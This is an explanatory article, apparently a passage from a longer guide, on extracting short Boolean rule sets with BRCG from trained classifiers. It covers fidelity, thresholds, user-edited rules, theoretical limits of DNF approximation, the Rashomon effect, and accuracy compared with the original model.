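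The remaining problem was also easy to find because the rules are readable. Neither of the two sample rule sets ever predicts that a Black woman will reoffend, so both miss every Black woman who does. The constraint did not prevent this because it did not treat Black women as a separate group. Lawless and colleagues suggest defining groups by race and gender together and adding a constraint for each pair of groups.

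## How is BRCG applied to a model that is already trained?

To apply BRCG to a trained model, an analyst fits it to that model's predictions in place of the true labels. The Hamming loss then measures disagreement with the model, so BRCG searches for the short rule set that best imitates it. The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose the inputs, a collection of cases to run through the original model, and set some of them aside for testing.
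2. Run the original model on every case and record its yes/no predictions.
3. Binarise the features, using only the cases kept for fitting to choose the thresholds.
4. Fit BRCG to the yes/no features and the model's predictions, under some complexity limit C (or, in BRCG-light, some pair of penalties).
5. Apply the rules to the test cases and calculate their fidelity.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for several complexity limits, and pick the rule set with the best balance of fidelity and length.

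None of these steps requires the true labels, though an analyst who has them can also compare the rules' accuracy with the model's. In step 6, an analyst who picks the best of twenty rule sets by their scores on the test cases will report a score that is slightly too high, so it is better to choose the rule set on one set of cases and report its fidelity on another.

Arya and colleagues suggested this use of BRCG, but their AIX360 toolkit groups it with methods that learn directly from labelled data, so users have to replace the true labels with the model's predictions themselves. This takes little code. In *ReasonX*, which uses a decision tree as the surrogate, one line stores a neural network's predictions and another passes them to the tree learner in place of the true labels.

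In *What Changed?*, Nair, Mattetti and colleagues (2021) followed this procedure with BRCG-light on seven data sets, the largest with 1.3 million cases. Their original models were random forests, XGBoost (an ensemble of boosted trees) and logistic regressions, which add up weighted features and turn the total into a probability. They fitted rules to each model's predictions on 80% of the cases and measured fidelity on the other 20%. They set the two penalties by trying a grid of values. The resulting rule sets had 7 to 52 conditions. On the Adult income data, fidelity was 94% for XGBoost but only 81% for the random forest, so fidelity can differ substantially between models trained on the same data.

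### Real or synthetic inputs

The original model can label any input, so the analyst is not limited to past cases with known outcomes. A bank could use last week's loan applications, even though nobody yet knows who will repay.

The model's own training cases are the most convenient ones for fitting the rules, and Nair and colleagues used them. However, if the model has memorised its training labels, its predictions on those cases will be almost identical to the labels. Rules fitted to these predictions will be nearly the same as rules learned from the true labels, and may poorly describe how the model treats new cases. Using real cases that the model has never seen avoids this problem.

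Synthetic cases help when real ones are scarce or confidential. *Smoothing the Black-Box* (2026), a paper on copying classifiers, trained copies on between a thousand and a million generated inputs. With a million, BRCG would have to use sampling. Generated inputs can also be implausible, such as a 19-year-old with 25 years of credit history. The model still classifies such an applicant, and BRCG may use part of its limited complexity to reproduce that classification. The choice of inputs also affects how well the rules generalise to new data.

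Sometimes the analyst cannot run the model. *Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2017) used public data sets that already contained a commercial or official model's risk scores. With such data, step 2 only requires reading the scores from a column.

### Predictions or scores

Most classifiers calculate a score, such as a 30% risk of default, and then compare it with a cut-off. BRCG accepts only the resulting yes or no, so the cut-off should be the one in actual use. If a bank refuses everyone with a risk above 20%, rules fitted at a cut-off of 50% describe a different policy from the bank's.

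Reducing scores to labels also loses information. With a cut-off of 50%, applicants with risks of 51% and 99% get the same label, so BRCG penalises a disagreement about either equally. *Smoothing the Black-Box* replaced the labels with each input's estimated distance from the point where the prediction changes, with a plus or minus sign to show which side it was on. This gave better copies than plain labels when the number of synthetic inputs was small or moderate. Tan and colleagues also avoided plain labels, training their readable models on the scores instead.

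BRCG cannot learn from distances or scores, but an analyst can recover some of this information by fitting separate rule sets at several cut-offs, for example one for applicants with a risk above 50% and another for those above 90%, or by switching to linear rule regression. This method, also in AIX360, predicts a number by adding up the weights of the clauses that a case satisfies. The reader has to do arithmetic to work out a prediction, whereas with BRCG one satisfied clause is enough to determine the prediction.

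### One rule set or one per class

A single rule set can reproduce both answers, because every case that satisfies no "yes" clause is a "no". But it gives a short reason only for "yes". To explain why someone in the earlier lending example is low risk, the bank has to say why both "high risk" clauses fail: the applicant has at least 5 accounts AND has either fewer than 7 accounts OR at most $1,000 of debt. This form, ORs joined by AND, is called conjunctive normal form (CNF). Nair and colleagues point out that a DNF for the negative class is equivalent to a CNF for the positive class. AIX360 offers both DNF and CNF rules.

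The alternative is to run BRCG twice, once for each answer. Daly, Mattetti and colleagues (2021) did this in *User Driven Model Adjustment via Boolean Rule Explanations* so that their system could show a clause for every prediction. The paper gives the following pair of rule sets, which predict whether a bank's customer will open a term deposit after a marketing call.

| Answer | Rules |
|---|---|
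| No | more than 5,076.2 employees, OR (the previous campaign did not succeed with this customer AND the call lasted at most 368 seconds) |
| Yes | (the call lasted more than 280 seconds AND the employment variation rate is at most −3), OR (the previous campaign succeeded AND there are at most 5,076.2 employees) |

These rules come from the paper's "full-knowledge rule set", which stands in for the user in the experiments. They therefore describe the data and don't explain the logistic regression. They do show that two rule sets learned independently can both cover a customer or both miss one. A customer whose previous campaign failed satisfies a clause in each set if the call lasted 300 seconds and the employment variation rate was −3.4. The same customer satisfies no clause in either set if the call lasted 400 seconds, the rate was −1.1 and the number of employees was 5,000.

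Overlaps and gaps do limited harm in Daly and colleagues' system, because the original model still makes the prediction and the rules only accompany it. If the rules are to replace the model, they need a default answer for the gaps and a way to resolve the overlaps. The fidelity score should then include those cases, because a score calculated only on cases that exactly one rule set covers would leave out the hard ones.

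### When one answer is rare

BRCG works best when the model assigns its two labels about equally often. Suppose a model labels 50 of 1,000 applicants "high risk", and the best available clause covers 30 of those 50 along with 40 of the other 950.

| Rule set | Overall fidelity | Agreement on the model's 50 "high" | Agreement on the model's 950 "low" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 95% | 0% | 100% |
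| With the clause | 94% | 60% | 95.8% |

BRCG will leave the clause out because the clause would remove 30 disagreements but add 40. The empty rule set that remains has a fidelity of 95% but explains nothing. If each missed "high" counts 19 times, the two groups have equal total weight. The clause then removes 570 weighted disagreements and adds 40, so BRCG includes it.

Nair and colleagues recommend either changing the weights in this way or resampling the data to make the classes more equal. The AIX360 documentation lists no weight setting for BRCG-light, so BRCG-light users have to resample. They should still measure fidelity on the natural mix of cases and report it separately for each class. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes per-class fidelity as a measure for unequal classes.

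The relevant class balance is that of the model's predictions. A conservative model may predict a rare outcome much less often than it occurs, so a table that looked balanced with the true labels can become imbalanced after step 2.

### Features and thresholds

The rules can use different inputs from the original model, as long as each row describes the same case in both. Daly and colleagues standardised the numerical features for the logistic regression, shifting and rescaling each one to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A rule about a standardised call length of 0.4 would be hard to read, so their rules give call length in seconds.

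A bigger problem arises when the model used a feature that the analyst's table lacks. BRCG will use features that correlate with the missing one, and the rules may then seem to show that the model relied on age, for example, when it relied on employment history. Tan and colleagues devised a statistical test for such missing features. They applied it to the widely used COMPAS data published by the news organisation ProPublica, and the result indicated that the data probably lacks at least one key feature used in the COMPAS risk scores.

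The choice of thresholds affects both the running time and the length of the rules. An AIX360 tutorial, *FeatureBinarizerFromTrees*, compares deciles with thresholds taken from small decision trees, using data on violent crime in 1,994 communities. Deciles turned 88 features into 1,528 yes/no columns. BRCG-light took 323 seconds to return five clauses with 17 conditions in total, which classified 83.2% of test cases correctly. Thresholds from a single tree with four levels produced only 28 columns. With these, BRCG-light took 4 seconds to return one clause with four conditions, which classified 83.6% correctly.

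Those figures come from a single split. The tutorial also averaged results over 30 splits, using four thresholds per feature instead of nine. Tree-based thresholds cut the average time from 104 to 7 seconds and the number of conditions from about 14 to 7, with no significant difference in accuracy.

All these rules and the trees were learned from true labels. For extraction, it makes sense to grow the trees on the original model's predictions instead, so that thresholds fall where those predictions change. Nair and colleagues used tree-based thresholds, which also shortened the running time considerably, for their largest data set, on lending.

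### More than two answers

BRCG can only separate "yes" from "no". For a model that sorts applicants into low, medium and high risk, Daly and colleagues suggest the standard one-versus-rest approach, in which the analyst runs BRCG once for each class, treating that class as "yes" and the others as "no". An applicant can then match more than one of the three resulting rule sets, or none.

*FROTE* (Alkan, Wei and colleagues, 2022) lists ways to resolve overlaps, though it considers conflicting rules from different experts. One is to remove the shared cases from both rules, so that A becomes "A AND NOT B" and B becomes "B AND NOT A". Another is to give the shared cases their own rule, with a probability for each class. The first option leaves the shared cases covered by neither rule. It can also make the rules much longer, because excluding a clause with three conditions means that at least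 one of the three must fail, which takes three clauses in DNF.

An ordered list of rules avoids overlaps because the first rule that applies determines the answer. The AIX360 version of RIPPER can produce an ordered list for several classes, but such a list is harder to read than an unordered rule set.

### Letting users edit the extracted rules

Daly and colleagues designed their system for policies that change faster than data accumulates. Suppose a bank approves applicants who are over 30, earn more than $50,000 and have a master's degree, and then lowers the age to 26. A model trained on the old decisions may still refuse a 28-year-old who now qualifies. The bank could relabel its old data or wait for enough new cases, and then retrain the model. With their system, staff can instead edit the extracted rule without changing the model.

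When a user changes "age over 30" to "age over 26", the system stores the original clause, the edited clause and a way of altering inputs that lie between the two. A 28-year-old who meets the other conditions then goes through these steps:

1. The model predicts a refusal.
2. The system finds that the applicant satisfies the edited clause, which calls for approval, but not the original one.
3. The system changes the age to 31, just past the old threshold, and runs the model on the altered input.

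The second prediction is final under a soft constraint, but a hard constraint applies the edited rule regardless of that prediction, so the applicant gets the loan. If the user instead tightens a rule's age threshold from 26 to 30, the system treats the 28-year-old as 25. For a categorical feature such as education, it substitutes another category.

Under the soft constraint, the model may still predict a refusal for a 31-year-old applicant who has recently missed several payments, because it also uses the payment history. This constraint therefore preserves what the model has learned about features that the rule leaves out. The hard constraint approves the applicant regardless, which is appropriate for a legal requirement but could be costly if the rule is only a rough summary.

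A soft constraint works well only if the model's predictions change near the rule's threshold. A logistic regression has no fixed age threshold, because each extra year adds the same amount to the total and the age at which the prediction flips depends on the applicant's income, education and other features. The rule's "over 30" approximates many flipping points, so moving someone from 28 to 31 changes the prediction only if that person was already close to approval. Daly and colleagues acknowledge that they treat the clauses as an approximation of the model's boundaries, and mention methods that search for the actual flipping point as an alternative.

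### Experiments with simulated users

Daly and colleagues simulated the user in these experiments. They fitted BRCG-light to all of the data to get the full-knowledge rule set, and to the logistic regression's predictions to get the extracted rules. Whenever the two rule sets gave a different clause or label for a case, and no earlier edit applied to it, the system recorded the full-knowledge version as the user's edit. They used four data sets, on tic-tac-toe boards, banknotes, bank marketing and breast cancer, and repeated each experiment 50 times with the data in a different order. They scored the predictions against the true labels, so the results show whether the edits improved predictions but not how faithful the extracted rules were to the logistic regression.

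In the first experiment, the researchers trained the model on 20% of the data and retrained it after each further 20%. Between retrainings, the soft constraint was more accurate than the model alone, and on most data sets it was also more accurate than the hard constraint. Evidently the model had learned something that short rules didn't capture. Tic-tac-toe was the exception, with the hard constraint more accurate than both the soft constraint and the model. Exact rules exist for that task, so a correct rule doesn't benefit from being combined with a model trained on too few boards.

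The second experiment compared an overlay whose model was trained only on the initial 20% of the data with a model that was repeatedly retrained. On the banknote data, the soft-constraint overlay performed only slightly worse without retraining. On tic-tac-toe, the retrained model overtook it after the first retraining.

The third experiment started with a very weak model, trained on 2% of the data, and compared editing with active learning, in which an algorithm picks the most informative cases for someone to label. Active learning labelled 10 cases at a time over 20 rounds and retrained the model after each round. It soon overtook the soft constraint, but the hard constraint quickly overtook active learning. Daly and colleagues conclude that feedback in the form of rules can be more effective than labels. However, the comparison favours the rules, because each clause from the full-knowledge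 rule set summarises the entire data set, including the test cases, while each label describes one case. A real user would know some things that the data doesn't show, but would not have rules already fitted to the test cases.

Alkan and colleagues, whose team overlapped with the earlier one, later tested both constraints with harsher edits. They extracted BRCG rules from a model, then randomly reversed a comparison, replaced a value and added a condition from another rule. Their score combined how well the model agreed with the edited rules, on the cases those rules covered, and how well it predicted all other cases. Across three types of model and two data sets, the soft constraint had almost no effect, changing the score by between −0.017 and +0.006. The hard constraint lowered the score by between 0.15 and 0.24 on average, with wide variation between runs.

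The researchers attribute this to rules that were too far from the model's own boundaries. The overlay's design may also contribute. Under a hard constraint, a case that satisfies the original clause but not the edited one gets the opposite label, so a drastic edit can reverse the answer for many people the new rule does not cover. Random edits are also a much more severe test than a policy change from 30 to 26.

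FROTE, their own method, puts the edits into the model itself. It generates artificial cases that satisfy the edited rules, adds them to the training data and retrains, keeping each batch only if the score on the training data improves. This raised the test score by 0.009 to 0.041 in the same comparison. The tool AIMEE (*AIMEE*, 2022) combines this kind of retraining with an interface for editing rules. In two user studies with 23 participants in total, *AIMEE* (2023) found that people interpreted the rules correctly.

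### Extracting rules again after retraining

After a model is retrained, the analyst has to extract its rules again, and the new rules may look quite different even if the model has hardly changed. When two features are strongly correlated, clauses that use either one can have similar fidelity, and a small change in the data may make BRCG switch from one to the other. Staff who had learned the old rules would then wrongly think the policy had changed.

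Nair and colleagues therefore added a penalty to the loss for each old clause that the new rule set drops. The penalty is a fraction of the number of cases. With 10,000 cases and a fraction of 0.001, BRCG drops an old clause only if doing so lowers the rest of the loss by more than 10. To test this, they took one extracted rule, changed the training labels of cases that only this rule covered, retrained the model and extracted rules again. With a small penalty and a strong change, comparing the old and new rule sets identified the altered rule in almost all runs, and the sets were still more alike than without the penalty. With a fraction of 0.1, equivalent to 1,000 disagreements in 10,000 cases, BRCG kept old clauses even when the data no longer supported them.

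The same comparison can be made between two different models. On the Adult income data, the forest and XGBoost had similar accuracies, 80% and 84%, but their rule sets scored only 0.44 for similarity, on a scale where 1 means matching rules cover exactly the same people. Nair and colleagues take this as a sign that the models behave differently. But some of the difference may come from the extraction, because the forest's rules gave different predictions from the forest on 19% of cases. Running both models on the same people and counting how often their predictions differ would show how much of the difference comes from the extraction.

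## Why can a few rules stand in for a complex classifier?

A few rules can stand in for a complex classifier because they only have to agree with it on the cases that occur, which are usually much easier to match than the full range of possible inputs. For many models, no short rule set agrees with the classifier on every input. Fidelity measures agreement on a sample of cases, so even a perfect score does not prove that the rules match the classifier everywhere.

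In tic-tac-toe, one of the two claims can be true while the other is false. The standard data set, which Dash and colleagues used, lists every possible final board when X moves first, and the task is to tell whether X has won. It contains 958 boards, of which 626 are wins for X, 316 are wins for O and 16 are draws. Ignoring the rules of the game, there are 19,683 ways to fill the nine squares with X, O or nothing.

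The rules "X has three in a row" and "O does not have three in a row" seem nearly identical if they are compared only on finished games. They agree on 98.3% of those boards and differ only on the 16 draws. On all 19,683 boards, they agree on only 41.9%, because most of those boards, including the empty one, have no line for either player.

### A task that suits rules

"X has three in a row" is already a DNF, with one clause for each of the eight winning lines, and BRCG recovered it from the true labels. Because these rules state what a win is, they are also right on the 18,725 boards that never end a game, which we could not have known from the test score alone.

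Other methods did worse on the same boards, although the same short rule set was there to find:

| Method | Test accuracy (%) | Average complexity |
|---|---|---|
| BRCG | 100.0 | 32.0 |
| Bayesian Rule Sets | 99.9 | 32.0 |
| Random forest | 98.8 | – |
| RIPPER | 98.2 | 32.9 |
| CART (a standard decision-tree learner) | 90.1 | 67.2 |
| Alternating minimisation | 84.3 | 24.9 |
| Block coordinate descent | 81.5 | 12.6 |

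The last two methods could use up to ten clauses, two more than they needed. Poor rules may therefore mean that the search failed to find good short rules, not that none exist.

BRCG's rules classified every test board correctly, so they disagreed with the forest exactly where the forest was wrong. Their fidelity to the forest therefore equalled the forest's accuracy, 98.8%, even though they were not fitted to its predictions. Rules that also reproduced the forest's mistakes would have to depart from the simple definition of a win.

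### Tasks that do not

Suppose a model answers "yes" when at least 6 of 11 yes/no features are present. A weighted sum can express this in one line by adding up the features and comparing the total with 6, whereas an exact DNF requires 462 clauses.

Each case with exactly six features present needs a clause that covers it. If that clause left out one of the six, it would also cover the case in which that feature is absent, which has only five features and should get a "no". The clause must therefore name all six, so it covers no other case with exactly six features present. There are 462 ways to choose 6 features from 11, so there must be at least 462 clauses of six conditions, for a complexity of 462 + 2,772 = 3,234. With 21 features and a threshold of 11, the number of clauses rises to 352,716. The general result is that, among functions in which an extra feature can never turn a "yes"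 into a "no", this majority function needs the most clauses. Blais and Tan (2013), in *Approximating Boolean functions with depth-2 circuits*, trace this result to a 1954 theorem by Quine.

Logistic regressions and the units of a neural network are built on weighted sums, so even a very simple model may have no short exact rule set.

Parity is harder to express in a few rules. Its answer is "yes" when an odd number of features is present, so changing any one feature flips the answer. A clause that left out a feature would cover both a "yes" and a "no", so every clause must name every feature and cover a single combination. Ten features need 512 clauses of ten conditions each. A theorem by Lupanov, which Blais and Tan also cite, shows that no function of ten features needs more clauses.

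Numerical features bring a similar problem when the model's boundary runs diagonally. Suppose a model approves applicants whose income and savings, each on a scale from 0 to 1, add up to more than 1. A clause such as "income over 0.4 AND savings over 0.5" covers a rectangle, and an OR of such clauses has a staircase for its edge. If applicants are spread evenly over the square, a staircase of k equal steps disagrees with the model on 1/(4k) of them:

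| Clauses | Complexity | Agreement with the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 75% |
| 2 | 5 | 87.5% |
| 5 | 14 | 95% |
| 10 | 29 | 97.5% |
| 25 | 74 | 99% |

Halving the disagreement takes twice as many clauses. With decile thresholds, the staircase here can have at most five steps without changing shape, because five steps use all nine deciles between the two features.

### What approximation gains

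A rule set that may be wrong on a few inputs can be far shorter than an exact one. O'Donnell and Wimmer proved this for the majority function in *Approximation by DNF* (2007). For any fixed error rate, the number of clauses needed grows only like 2^(c√n), where n is the number of features and c is a constant. An exact rule set needs a number of clauses that grows almost like 2^n.

Yang and Tan (2020), in *Approximating Boolean Functions with Disjunctive Normal Form*, set out a construction that draws the clauses at random. Each clause names w randomly chosen features, and there are about 0.69 × 2ʷ clauses. That number makes a "yes" a coin toss for a case with exactly half its features present. Each extra feature raises the chance that some clause holds, and the chance climbs steeply. With 100 features and w = 10 there are 710 clauses, and the chance of a "yes" is as follows:

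| Features present | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of "yes" | 0.4% | 7% | 50% | 99% | almost 100% |

An exact DNF for "at least 51 of 100" would need about 10²⁹ clauses, far more than the 710 used here. Nearly all the errors fall close to the threshold. If every combination of features is equally likely, most cases do too, and overall agreement is only about 73%. If no case had between 41 and 59 features present, agreement would be at least 92%.

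Allowing some errors simplifies parity much less. Yang and Tan split the features into two halves and answer "yes" when either half has an odd number of true features. This is right whenever the total is odd, because exactly one half is then odd. When the total is even, it is wrong only if both halves are odd. The rule is therefore right on three quarters of all inputs. For ten features, it takes 32 clauses of five conditions instead of 512 clauses of ten. Blais and Tan proved that this is close to the best possible, since a DNF that agrees with ten-feature parity on 90% of inputs must contain a clause with at least eight conditions.

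They also showed that almost every function of n features needs on the order of 2ⁿ/n clauses, even for a rough approximation. So if a short rule set matches a model, the match must be due to something special about the model or the cases, rather than to the DNF form itself.

It is hard to say in general which classifiers a few rules can imitate. Even a classifier whose answer would flip for only a few single-feature changes may need a very long set of rules. O'Donnell and Wimmer found one with n features where, on average, only about log n of the n possible single-feature changes would flip the answer. Turning on extra features also never changes its answer from "yes" to "no". Yet a DNF that matches it on 99% of inputs must be exponentially long.

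Long clauses contribute little, because a clause with w conditions holds for only 1/2ʷ of all combinations of feature values. According to *Sharper bounds on the Fourier concentration of DNFs* (2021), a DNF with s clauses needs no clause longer than log₂(s/ε) conditions if an error of ε is acceptable. With 100 clauses and an error of 1%, every clause with 14 or more conditions can be removed. *DNF Sparsification and a Faster Deterministic Counting Algorithm* (2012) adds that once the clauses are short, the number needed depends only on their length and the permitted error, not on the number of features.

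These theorems all give every combination of features equal weight, but in real tables some combinations are much more common than others. Under equal weighting, ten yes-or-no conditions all hold for one row in 1,024. If the conditions usually go together, such as owning a home, having a long credit history and never missing a payment, all ten can hold for a third of a bank's customers.

### Why real cases are easier

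Real cases fill only a tiny part of the input space, and rules can give any answer on the rest. Twenty yes/no features have more than a million combinations, so a bank with 10,000 past applicants has seen at most 1% of them. Binarisation adds combinations that cannot occur. A numerical feature with nine thresholds becomes 18 columns, which would allow 262,144 combinations if they were independent, but a number can fall into only ten intervals.

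Sparse data alone does not make rules short. If a model's answers on those 10,000 applicants followed no pattern, a rule set would have to list them almost one by one. Two other properties of real data do more to keep rules short. Its features carry overlapping information, and its cases tend to lie away from the model's boundary.

The 11-feature example can be reworked to include both. The rule "at least two of the first three features" has three clauses and a complexity of 9. If all 2,048 combinations are equally likely, it agrees with the model, "at least 6 of 11", on 69.1% of cases. Now suppose there are two equally common types of case, one where each feature is present with a probability of 90% and one where that probability is 10%. The rule then agrees with the model on 97.2% of cases.

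The distribution of cases has changed but the model has not, so the exact rule set still has 462 clauses. When all combinations are equally likely, 45% of cases have five or six features present, where a single feature decides the answer. With two types of case, only 0.3% do. Each of the eleven features is now an imperfect sign of which type a case is, and three of them indicate the type nearly as well as all eleven.

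There is fair evidence that features carry overlapping information in practice. In the AIX360 tutorial on violent crime, one short clause predicted as well as a much longer rule set. But the tutorial fitted its rules to true labels rather than a classifier's predictions, so it shows only that most of the 88 features were not needed for prediction. A model trained on the same data might still use all of them.

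The argument that most cases lie far from the decision boundary is weaker, and it depends on the task. Suppose a credit model's scores are calibrated, so about 70% of the applicants it scores at 70% default. With a cut-off of 50%, the model's accuracy equals its average confidence. If it is right 72% of the time, roughly the accuracy of BRCG's rules on the FICO data, then at most 55% of applicants can get a prediction with at least 90% confidence. So on hard prediction tasks, many people score near the cut-off. A few rules may still reproduce the model's decisions, because a large group of similar applicants may all score 60%, and one clause can cover the whole group. An analyst with access to the scores can check whether the rules' disagreements with the model cluster around the cut-off.

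### Cleaner labels

A trained model's predictions can be easier to fit than the labels it learned from. If two applicants have identical features and only one of them defaulted, no rule can predict both outcomes correctly. The model removes this noise by giving both applicants the same prediction, which a rule can match. Real data sets often contain a lot of label noise, and *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that between 8% and 38.5% of their labels are wrong.

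The results for TREPAN and for Ba and Caruana's speech network give this reason some support, because in both cases imitating a model worked better than learning from the original labels. However, neither experiment used short rule sets.

Labels can also be free of noise and still be complex, as with parity. And if the model has memorised its training labels, rules fitted to its predictions on the training cases have to fit the errors in those labels too.

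### Many models fit equally well

The best-developed explanation starts from the observation that many different models often fit the same data about equally well, which Leo Breiman named the Rashomon effect in 2001. Breiman still believed that accurate models usually have to be complex. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that the Rashomon effect undermines this belief, because if there are many good models, some of them are probably simple.

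Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019) formalised this idea in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*. The Rashomon set contains every model whose training loss is within some margin θ of the best, and the Rashomon ratio is the share of all models considered that belong to this set. Suppose there are 100,000 models and 1% of them are in the Rashomon set. If the simple models were drawn at random from these, 526 of them would be enough to guarantee, with 99% probability, that the best simple model performs nearly as well as the best model overall.

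The paper acknowledges that simple models are not a random draw. Its more realistic theorem assumes that every good complex model has a simple model close to it, and that nearby models have similar losses. The first assumption can fail for short rule sets. For example, no short DNF is close to ten-feature parity when all feature combinations are equally likely. The paper also acknowledges that most of its conditions are hard to verify in practice.

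They therefore looked for indirect evidence in 38 classification data sets. They estimated the Rashomon ratio by sampling 250,000 decision trees of depth seven for each split of the data, then trained five standard kinds of model, from logistic regression to random forests. Where the ratio was largest, all five had similar training accuracy, within about 5 percentage points. This gives analysts a quick test. If several very different methods perform about equally well, a search for a short rule set is worth the computing time. The search is necessary because even the "large" ratios were around one tree in 10³⁹.

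Semenova and colleagues (2023) attribute the existence of so many good models to noise. Random errors in the labels make training scores a poorer guide to performance on new data. An analyst who notices this switches to simpler models, such as shallower trees, and a larger share of the models in a simpler class is close to the best. The researchers confirmed this difference in share for trees on 14 data sets, where it fell steadily as the permitted depth rose from one to seven. When they flipped up to a quarter of the labels in 12 data sets, the number of good trees rose on average. They acknowledge that the evidence linking noise to the number of good models comes mostly from experiments of this kind.

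Rudin gives the example of her team's work predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York. The records were very messy, some about equipment dating from the 1880s, and no complex method beat logistic regression. She limits the argument to noisy problems. Chance plays little part in whether a photograph contains a chair, and on such tasks complex neural networks do far better than simpler models.

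BRCG's results fit this pattern only loosely. When Dash and colleagues tuned their rules for accuracy, the average complexity was 4.5 on a diabetes data set and about 124 on chemical-sensor data. A random forest was only 76% accurate on the diabetes data and almost perfect on the sensor data. But the diabetes data set is also much smaller, and small samples favour short rules. On the mushroom data, which has almost no noise, a complexity of 18 was enough for a perfect score. Rudin's examples of simple models also include small trees and sums of one-feature curves, some of which have no short DNF.

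### Accurate rules and faithful rules

The Rashomon argument gives reason to expect that some short rule set will predict defaults as accurately as the bank's neural network. It does not follow that the rules will make the same predictions as the network, and noise makes this less likely. Semenova and colleagues measured how often the good models for a data set disagree on individual cases. In most of their data sets, adding noise tended to increase both the number of good models and how often they disagreed.

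A second difficulty is that when BRCG learns from a model's predictions, the labels contain no randomness, because the model always gives the same answer to the same input. Under Rudin's distinction, this is a noise-free problem even if the original task was extremely noisy, and the Rashomon effect may be much weaker. The minimum length of faithful rules then depends on the function the model has learned.

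Nair and colleagues trained a forest and an XGBoost model for the same task on the same Adult income data, so the Rashomon argument applies equally to both. Yet the extracted rules imitated XGBoost much better than they imitated the forest.

A model without a short rule set may still have a simple description of another kind. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson et al., 2026) examines large pretrained networks that read a whole labelled table and predict the labels of new rows. One, TabICLv2, behaves much as if it averaged its internal representations of each class and assigned each new row to the nearest average. This description met the study's tests of faithfulness on 43 of 49 data sets. The same procedure failed for TabPFNv2, a network about as accurate as TabICLv2, cutting its accuracy from 85% to 52%. The procedure is short, but it uses quantities inside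 the network, so a loan officer could not apply it to an application form.

Rudin draws a more radical conclusion from the Rashomon argument, that simple models should replace complex ones for noisy, high-stakes decisions such as lending. If short rules predict defaults as well as the network but often disagree with it, they explain the network poorly but are still a good candidate to replace it.

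## How much accuracy is lost against the original model?

A fidelity score limits how much accuracy extracted rules can lose, but the limit is loose. Suppose a model is right on 90% of cases and the rules agree with it on 92%. The rules disagree with the model on the other 8%, so their accuracy can differ from the model's by at most 8 percentage points and may be anywhere from 82% to 98%.

The position within this range depends on how often the model is right when the two disagree. Let d be the share of cases on which they disagree, and p the share of those disagreements in which the model is right. The rules get a share dp of cases wrong that the model got right, and a share d(1 − p) right that the model got wrong, so:

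loss in accuracy = d × (2p − 1)

When the rules disagree with the original model on 8% of cases (d = 8%), they lose 4.8 percentage points of accuracy if the model is right in four out of five disagreements, 1.6 points if it is right in three out of five, and nothing if it is right in half. An analyst with true labels for the test cases can calculate p, the share of disagreements in which the model is right. Without labels, the fidelity score gives only the range of possible losses.

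Rules also cannot correct more mistakes than the model makes. If their fidelity to the same model were 85%, they would disagree with it on 15% of cases. The model is wrong on only 10%, so the rules would make new mistakes on at least 5% of cases and be right on at most 95%.

On the Adult income data, Nair and colleagues extracted BRCG rules from an XGBoost model that was 84% accurate. The rules matched the model on 94% of cases, so the rules' accuracy must lie between 78% and 90%. The random forest in the same study was 80% accurate and the rules matched it on 81% of cases, which allows anything from 61% to 99%. The surrogate tree in *ReasonX* had a fidelity of 92.1% to an ensemble with 85.1% accuracy, so the surrogate's accuracy is between 77.2% and 93.0%. A tree of the same depth learned from the labels was 80.2% accurate, so even a fidelity above 90% does not establish whether the surrogate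 predicts better than a tree trained without the ensemble.

### When the rules are more accurate than the model

Extracted rules are more accurate than the model they imitate if the model is wrong in more than half of their disagreements. This can happen because short rules leave out the model's small exceptions. Suppose a bank's training data include one applicant with a steady job and a long credit history who defaulted through bad luck. An overfitted model may predict default for everyone who closely resembles this applicant, although nine out of ten of them would repay. A clause that reproduced this exception would add several units of complexity and remove only a few disagreements, so BRCG leaves it out. The rules then predict repayment for the whole group and are right for nine out of ten.

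The same limit also removes real exceptions. If the people in that small group usually do default, the model is right in nearly all of these disagreements and the rules lose accuracy. Rules that imitate the model are therefore more accurate than it only if the fine detail they leave out is mostly noise.

Tic-tac-toe is the extreme case, but BRCG learned its perfect rules there from the true labels, not from another model's predictions. In *Rule-based approximation of black-box classifiers for tabular data*, Maszczyk, Kozielski and Sikora (2022) tested imitation on 29 data sets, using a different rule learner from BRCG. Their rules for XGBoost, about 38 per data set, agreed with it on 90% of test cases on average. Against the true labels, the rules did not beat XGBoost on any data set in balanced accuracy, which averages the share of correct answers within each class.

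Maszczyk and colleagues asked whether rules might do well if they no longer had to separate cases that even a complex model gets wrong, and they concluded from this result that the rules do not. That conclusion is fair for XGBoost, which has its own protections against overfitting and so leaves less noise for short rules to remove. They did not publish the same comparison for their neural networks or forests. Craven and Shavlik's four TREPAN trees were also less accurate than the networks they imitated. Rules can be more accurate than the original model, but this improvement is not reliable.

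### BRCG against random forests

The best-known accuracy figures for BRCG come from rules that were never meant to imitate a model. Dash and colleagues trained BRCG and random forests on the true labels of 15 data sets and scored both against the true labels in ten-fold cross-validation. The forest had the higher mean accuracy on ten data sets and BRCG on five. Here are five of the results, with the standard error of each mean:

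| Data set | BRCG accuracy (%) | Forest accuracy (%) | BRCG complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 78.9 ± 2.4 | 82.5 ± 0.7 | 11.3 |
| WDBC (breast cancer) | 94.0 ± 1.2 | 97.2 ± 0.2 | 13.9 |
| Adult (income) | 83.5 ± 0.3 | 84.7 ± 0.1 | 88.0 |
| Magic (telescope signals) | 85.3 ± 0.3 | 86.6 ± 0.1 | 93.0 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 98.8 ± 0.1 | 32.0 |

On the heart data, the forest is 3.6 points more accurate than the rules, one of the two largest gaps in its favour, but the data cover only 299 patients and the rules' mean is uncertain by 2.4 points. The forest's 1.3-point advantage on the telescope data is much better established.

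The forest's average lead over BRCG across the 15 data sets is only 0.3 points, and the median is 0.4. The average is misleading because one data set, on recognising musk molecules, lowers it considerably. BRCG leads by 9.4 points there, and without that data set the forest's average lead is 1.0 point. The forest was probably unusually weak on musk, since its accuracy of 86.2% is below the 90.1% of a single decision tree.

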